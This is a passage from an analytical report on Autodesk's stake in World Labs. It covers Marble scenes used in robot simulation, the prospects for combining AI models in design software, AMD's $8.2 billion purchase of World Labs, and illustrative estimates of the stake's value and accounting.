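The clearest figure for how long work with Marble takes comes from robotics. Researchers train and test robots in simulation because real robots are slow, expensive and easy to break. Each simulation needs a virtual environment, and NVIDIA, which makes the Isaac Sim robot simulator, says building one by hand often takes weeks.

In *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble*, World Labs describes how two researchers, Hang Yin and Abhishek Joshi, used generated scenes instead. For larger environments, they joined several Marble worlds. They exported splats for the appearance and a collider mesh for the surfaces a robot can bump into. Yin converted both to USD, a format for exchanging whole 3D scenes between programs, and loaded them into Isaac Sim. Joshi used a different physics simulator, MuJoCo, and made images of the results in Blender, a free, open-source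 3D program.

The robots included an industrial arm stacking bins, two four-legged robots walking, and another arm in a kitchen that a person controlled remotely. World Labs says the process, from generating the world to running the simulation, can take hours instead of the days or weeks traditional methods need.

A time saving of that size is plausible, because modelling a cluttered kitchen by hand is slow. But the figure is World Labs' own, and going from "days or weeks" to "hours" could mean a saving of anywhere from about half to well over 90 percent. NVIDIA's estimate of weeks isn't fully independent either, since the company invested in World Labs and benefits when more people use Isaac Sim.

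These researchers' setup resembles Green's example of a designed object in a generated setting. The robot arm has an exact model, with known joint positions and weights, and a conventional simulator calculates its movements. Marble supplies only the kitchen. Autodesk could test a new machine in a generated factory the same way, provided that nobody relied on the factory's dimensions.

### Combining three kinds of model

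Green expected future tools to combine language models, world models and neural CAD, which makes sense because each is good at something the others do badly.

Suppose a hotel wants a new reception desk that wheelchair users can approach comfortably. A language model could turn the request into a list of requirements, including counter height and knee space. A world model could reconstruct the lobby from photographs and show where the desk would go. Neural CAD could propose an editable desk, and Autodesk's conventional geometry engine could keep the counter at exactly the required height. The world model could then show the finished design in the lobby for the hotel's approval.

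Li made a similar point in Autodesk's announcement, saying that "reconciling the semantic, spatial, and physical is the next great frontier of AI". "Semantic" here refers to meaning, such as knowing that an object is a reception desk and what people do at one.

The two main ways to combine the models are to keep them separate and pass files and instructions between them, or to train one large model on text, scenes and CAD designs together. A single model might learn connections that separate models might not, such as how the look of a joint relates to the way a carpenter makes it. But training it would require World Labs' scenes and Autodesk's designs in the same training set. The deal did not include sharing data, so separate models were the more realistic option.

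World Labs had built something like part of this by November. In its new version of Chisel, an agent running on Google's Gemini arranges the scene and Atlas supplies the appearance. That covers two of Green's three kinds of model, but not neural CAD.

Passing work from one model to another may be the hardest part. In the EngiWorld tests, AI agents almost always failed when they had to carry a design from one engineering program to another, even though those programs share some file formats for exact geometry. In the hotel example, a scale error in the reconstructed lobby would carry over to the desk, so Neural CAD might produce a precise desk that is too long for the wall.

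### What had appeared by late 2026

No joint product, plug-in, paper or demonstration appears in the places most likely to feature one. World Labs' *Research & Insights* lists eleven posts and news items between the funding announcement and 12 November, and none has Autodesk in its title. World Labs' *Marble Labs* lists 17 case studies, whose titles and descriptions name partners such as HTC and NVIDIA but not Autodesk. One case study is about architecture and interior design, the field where a collaboration would matter most to Autodesk's revenue.

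Autodesk's annual conference was an obvious occasion to show joint work. Autodesk's *Inside AU 2026* (2026) promoted an opening keynote by Anagnost and the chief technology officer, Raji Arasu. Autodesk's (2026) main press release from the event, dated 15 September, presented new AI agents for its three industry clouds, which are online platforms for different groups of customers. The release's headline and summary do not mention World Labs. The companies could still have given a small demonstration in one of the hundreds of sessions held over the three days. They could also have published a joint paper at an academic conference without promoting it.

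World Labs developed closer links with other 3D software. Its documentation index lists separate guides for moving Marble worlds into Blender, the visual-effects program Houdini, and the game engines Unity and Unreal Engine, but none for Maya, 3ds Max or any other Autodesk program. In November, World Labs advertised on its home page that developers could bring Atlas into existing tools "including Blender", the only outside program it named there.

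Blender, which competes with Maya and 3ds Max, became much better at handling World Labs' output that month. Until then, users generally relied on add-ons. One of these, SplatForge, drew the splats separately from the rest of the scene, so artists needed extra steps to combine the two in a finished film, according to World Labs. Blender 5.3 can open both of Marble's splat formats and draw them with its own renderers, without an add-on, according to Rubloff's site. An artist could therefore put a designed object into a generated room using free software.

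Maya and 3ds Max users can still use Marble's output, because its meshes are in a common format and Autodesk has been adding its own splat tools. But they would get this through ordinary file exchange, which any software company can use without investing in World Labs.

Autodesk announced plans for research and an exchange of ideas, so the lack of a joint product doesn't mean it broke a promise. Nine months is also a short time for research to reach customers, and the companies may have done more in private than either has shown. Any later integration would need the cooperation of AMD, which now owns World Labs.

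## AMD's purchase of World Labs and Autodesk's stake

On 28 September 2026, four weeks after World Labs introduced Atlas, AMD agreed to buy the company for about $8.2 billion, all in AMD shares. AMD designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that most AI developers use to train and run their models. It expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year if regulators approved, according to *AMD agrees to buy Fei-Fei Li’s World Labs for $8.2bn in stock* (Dina, 2026). It completed the purchase on 16 November.

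The price was higher than Autodesk's revenue for its previous financial year, so Autodesk was unlikely to make a competing offer.

### AMD's reasons

A new chip takes years to design, so AMD has to predict what calculations AI models will need when the chip goes on sale. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said this requires "a deep understanding of how models are evolving". Dina reports that AMD expects reasoning, robotics and simulation to put new demands on its hardware and wants World Labs' researchers to help it plan for them. In *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*, Gibson (2026) likewise describes the aim as building hardware, software and systems around the needs of new models.

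Atlas suggests what the researchers could contribute. Generating an image from a hundred earlier ones takes a lot of memory and fast arithmetic, and the people who built the model should know which of the two slows it down.

Li argued that AI research also needs chip designers, writing in a post that "without having a focused hardware effort, AI is hobbled in efficiency" (quoted in Oreskovic, 2026, *AMD acquires Fei-Fei Li’s physical AI startup World Labs for $8.2 billion*). She said the two companies had begun a technical partnership in 2025 to train and run World Labs' models more efficiently on AMD's GPUs, and had come to see a merger as a natural fit. AMD was also a World Labs shareholder before the acquisition.

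Journalists put more emphasis on Nvidia, AMD's main rival. Oreskovic notes that Nvidia has built its own world models and works with Wayve, a self-driving car company. Singal (2026) concludes in *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* that the purchase narrows Nvidia's lead "a little". AMD's shares barely moved in after-hours trading on the day of the announcement.

Li joined AMD as an executive vice president and chief scientist, Evertiq reports. AMD said the World Labs team would continue its research on AI models, and World Labs said Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall would keep leading the team with Li. AMD also plans for the researchers to work with its engineers on new products, according to EconoTimes.

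None of these reasons involves design software or construction. Dina mentions Autodesk only in a list of the investors from February.

### From World Labs shares to AMD shares

In a typical all-stock purchase, the board and main shareholders of the company being sold approve a merger. When the merger closes, each of the acquired company's shares becomes a right to receive a certain number of the buyer's shares. At a hypothetical price of $500 per AMD share, AMD would pay $8.2 billion by issuing 16.4 million shares, and an investor with 4 percent of World Labs would receive 656,000 of them.

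An investor with a stake as small as Autodesk's usually can't refuse a sale. Contracts between start-ups and their investors often contain a "drag-along" clause, which requires minority shareholders to accept a sale that the main shareholders have approved.

The value of the payment also depends on whether the agreement fixes the number of AMD shares or their total dollar value. If the number is fixed, World Labs shareholders gain or lose as AMD's share price moves before completion. If the dollar value is fixed, AMD issues more shares when its share price falls and fewer when it rises. Evertiq's *AMD to acquire World Labs in $8.2 billion all-stock deal* (2026) gave the value as about $8.2 billion in September, and Telecompaper's *AMD completes World Labs takeover* gave the same figure after completion. The companies may have fixed the value, or Telecompaper may have repeated the September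 estimate.

An agreement can also treat some shareholders differently. Nvidia had invested in World Labs in February, so an ordinary share exchange would have made Nvidia a shareholder in AMD, its closest rival. AMD could have avoided this by paying Nvidia in cash, but there is no public evidence that it did. News reports describe the deal as all-stock.

Autodesk very probably received AMD shares for its World Labs stake, though neither company appears to have said what it received. Autodesk probably still owned the stake when the deal closed. It reported in its quarterly filing that its private shareholdings had a total book value of $392 million on 31 July, up from $346 million six months earlier. The total would almost certainly have fallen if Autodesk had sold a $200 million holding in between. It could have sold the stake between August and November, but private shares usually have transfer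 restrictions.

It is less certain that Autodesk still holds the AMD shares. If AMD issued them without registering them with the US securities regulator, the new owners would generally have to wait at least six months, until mid-May 2027, before selling them on the market. AMD could let them sell sooner by registering the shares for resale. In 2025 it filed a *Form S-3ASR* covering the resale of 9,076,810 shares by another group of shareholders. Such a filing lists the sellers and how many shares each may sell, so one for World Labs' former shareholders could reveal the size of Autodesk's stake. There is no public sign of one so far.

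Autodesk has good reasons to sell its AMD shares once it is free to. They would amount to far less than 1 percent of AMD, too little to give Autodesk any influence. Autodesk also borrowed $1 billion on 3 August to help pay for MaintainX and has to repay it within 364 days. The shares, worth $328 million, would cover about a third of that loan. But Autodesk might keep them if it expects them to rise, or if selling would bring forward a tax bill.

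### What the stake might be worth

The value of Autodesk's stake at AMD's price depends mainly on how much World Labs was worth in the February round. If *V* is that valuation with the new money included, and nothing else changed the stake,

value of the stake = $200 million × ($8.2 billion / *V*)

The table gives illustrations, not figures from either company.

| World Labs' valuation after the round | Autodesk's share | Value at $8.2 billion | Change from $200 million |
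|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 4.0% | $328 million | +64% |
| $6 billion | 3.3% | $273 million | +37% |
| $8.2 billion | 2.4% | $200 million | None |
| $10 billion | 2.0% | $164 million | −18% |

The $5 billion row applies if the valuation reported in January included the new money, and the $6 billion row applies if it didn't. The higher valuations apply if World Labs got a better price in the final, larger round.

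Autodesk probably wouldn't have lost money even at a $10 billion valuation. Start-up investors usually hold preferred shares, which typically let them take either their original investment or their percentage of the sale price. At that valuation, Autodesk's percentage would be worth $164 million, so it would choose to get its $200 million back.

Some preferred shares return the investor's money and also pay a share of what is left. If every World Labs investor had such shares, AMD's payment would first return the roughly $1.23 billion they had put in, leaving $6.97 billion to divide. Autodesk would then get back its $200 million and, with a 4 percent stake, receive another $279 million, for a total of $479 million. Popular start-ups rarely have to offer investors such generous terms.

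Other unknowns would have smaller effects. World Labs may have issued new shares after February, perhaps to employees or to the owners of SceniX, the robotics company it bought in July. This dilution would have reduced every existing shareholder's percentage. Part of the $8.2 billion may also be awards to keep employees at AMD, which outside investors would not receive.

AMD's earlier investment could have the opposite effect. AMD already owned some of World Labs and did not need to buy those shares. If the $8.2 billion covers only the other shareholders' shares, each of those shares was worth more than it would be if the price covered the whole company.

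| Assumption | Value of a stake that was 4% in February |
|---|---|
| Nothing else changes | $328 million |
| AMD's share price falls 10 percent after the companies fix the number of shares | $295 million |
| World Labs issues 5 percent more shares after February | $312 million |
| $500 million of the price goes to employee awards | $308 million |
| AMD already owned 5 percent, and the price covers only the other 95 percent | $345 million |

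Several of these could apply at once. AMD's share price also continues to affect the value for as long as Autodesk keeps the shares.

### How the stake appears in Autodesk's accounts

Autodesk values its shares in private companies using a method that US accounting rules call the "measurement alternative". The recorded value changes only after a new sale of similar shares or a clear loss in value, so it can stay the same for a year even if the start-up does very well.

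World Labs' funding round is a plausible source of the $60 million increase that Autodesk reported for February to April, because World Labs announced the round in that period. If Autodesk bought its shares in January for less than other investors paid in February, it would have had to raise the shares' value to match. Autodesk reported no further increases between May and July, and it reported $15 million of reductions from February to July.

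If the whole $60 million came from World Labs, which is only a guess, Autodesk's stake was worth $260 million at the price of the February round, or 5.2 percent of a company valued at $5 billion. At AMD's price, the same stake would be worth about $426 million.

AMD's shares trade on Nasdaq, so different accounting rules apply. Autodesk would value them at their market price each quarter and include any rise or fall in its profit. If its books showed the World Labs stake at $200 million and it received AMD shares worth $328 million, it would record a gain of $128 million under "interest and other income". That category came to only $52 million in the six months to July, so investors would notice the gain. If AMD's shares then fell by 10 percent, Autodesk's pre-tax profit would be $33 million lower, even if its software business was doing well.

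Autodesk's third-quarter results do not include the exchange because the quarter ended on 31 October, before AMD completed the purchase. Autodesk (2026) published the results on 24 November, eight days after the purchase was completed. Its profit for the quarter was $563 million, up 64 percent from $343 million a year earlier, although Faisal wrote that profit had "more than doubled".

This increase probably doesn't include a gain from World Labs. AMD signed the agreement during the quarter, but a company normally records such a gain when the sale closes, and this sale was still pending in October. Revenue growth is a more ordinary explanation, since Autodesk's revenue was about $310 million higher than a year earlier, while its profit rose by $220 million. Management credited strength in construction, emerging markets and subscription renewals for the growth in its largest group of products,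 according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Autodesk Q3 2027* (2026).

Autodesk's next annual report, for the year to 31 January 2027, should show whether it has kept its AMD shares. Autodesk filed its previous annual report in early March. In July it listed no shares in individual public companies among its investments. If it still owns AMD shares at the end of January, it should report a new holding of listed shares, probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and its total for private companies should drop by about half. If it has sold them, the proceeds should appear in its cash flow statement.

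### Whether Autodesk is still an adviser

Neither company appears to have said whether Autodesk still advises World Labs. A takeover doesn't automatically cancel a company's contracts, so a written advisory agreement could still be in force, although such agreements often let one side withdraw if the other changes owner. Autodesk and World Labs never published an agreement, and the role may have been an informal understanding that came with the investment.

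Much will depend on whether the people involved want to keep talking. Li, Johnson and Mildenhall still lead the research, and Autodesk's knowledge of geometry is no less useful to them under AMD. But Li now has a much wider job, and Autodesk has to compete with AMD's chip engineers and AMD's other customers for her attention.

Both sides also have new reasons to be careful about what they share. World Labs' researchers will probably learn about chips that AMD hasn't announced, and discussing their next model could reveal something about those chips. Autodesk may be reluctant to describe its product plans to a company that also does business with its competitors. These concerns might not end the relationship, but they could make the conversations less open than the ones Anagnost described in February.

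### What AMD's ownership could mean for Autodesk

Autodesk could benefit from AMD's resources. An independent World Labs would probably have needed to raise more money within a few years, and might have had to drop research that investors didn't like. AMD can fund the work from its own revenue and supply the chips. If AMD's engineers halve the computing cost of generating a scene, World Labs could charge less, and an architect could try more versions of a lobby on the same budget.

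AMD also has little reason to keep the models from Autodesk. It doesn't sell CAD software, and it benefits when software companies adopt AI that runs well on its chips. Many architects and engineers already run Autodesk's programs on computers with AMD processors. Oreskovic reports that Su said AMD wanted to "strengthen the open AI ecosystem". Su did not promise that AMD would publish World Labs' models for anyone to download, but if it did, Autodesk could train them further on its own data without sending customers' designs to another company.

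But Autodesk's competitors could use cheaper or openly published models too, and Autodesk would not have needed to invest $200 million to use them.

The takeover also weakens Autodesk's argument that it could shape the research. Suppose World Labs has enough money and computing power to train its next model on either CAD designs with exact dimensions and materials or millions of hours of video that would help robots predict how objects move, but not both. An independent World Labs might have chosen the CAD designs to win customers in architecture and manufacturing. AMD would also consider which project would help it learn more about future demand for chips, and it would probably prefer the video because robotics is one of the reasons it gave for the purchase.

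With such a small stake and no known board seat, however, Autodesk had limited influence to lose.

AMD's priorities might also help Autodesk indirectly. A robot that picks up a box needs to predict how heavy and slippery it is and whether it will bend. If World Labs teaches its models to simulate these properties for robots, some of the same work could help engineers who design machines. It would be less useful for architects, who need fire ratings, room layouts and editable walls more than simulations of how objects move or bend.

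The evidence so far suggests that Autodesk is more likely to lose influence than to benefit greatly. AMD now controls the research and has explained what it wants from it, while most of the benefits for Autodesk depend on decisions AMD hasn't announced. Autodesk could still negotiate a licence or joint research contract with AMD, but would need to offer something in return, such as design data or a commitment to use AMD's chips for its cloud services.
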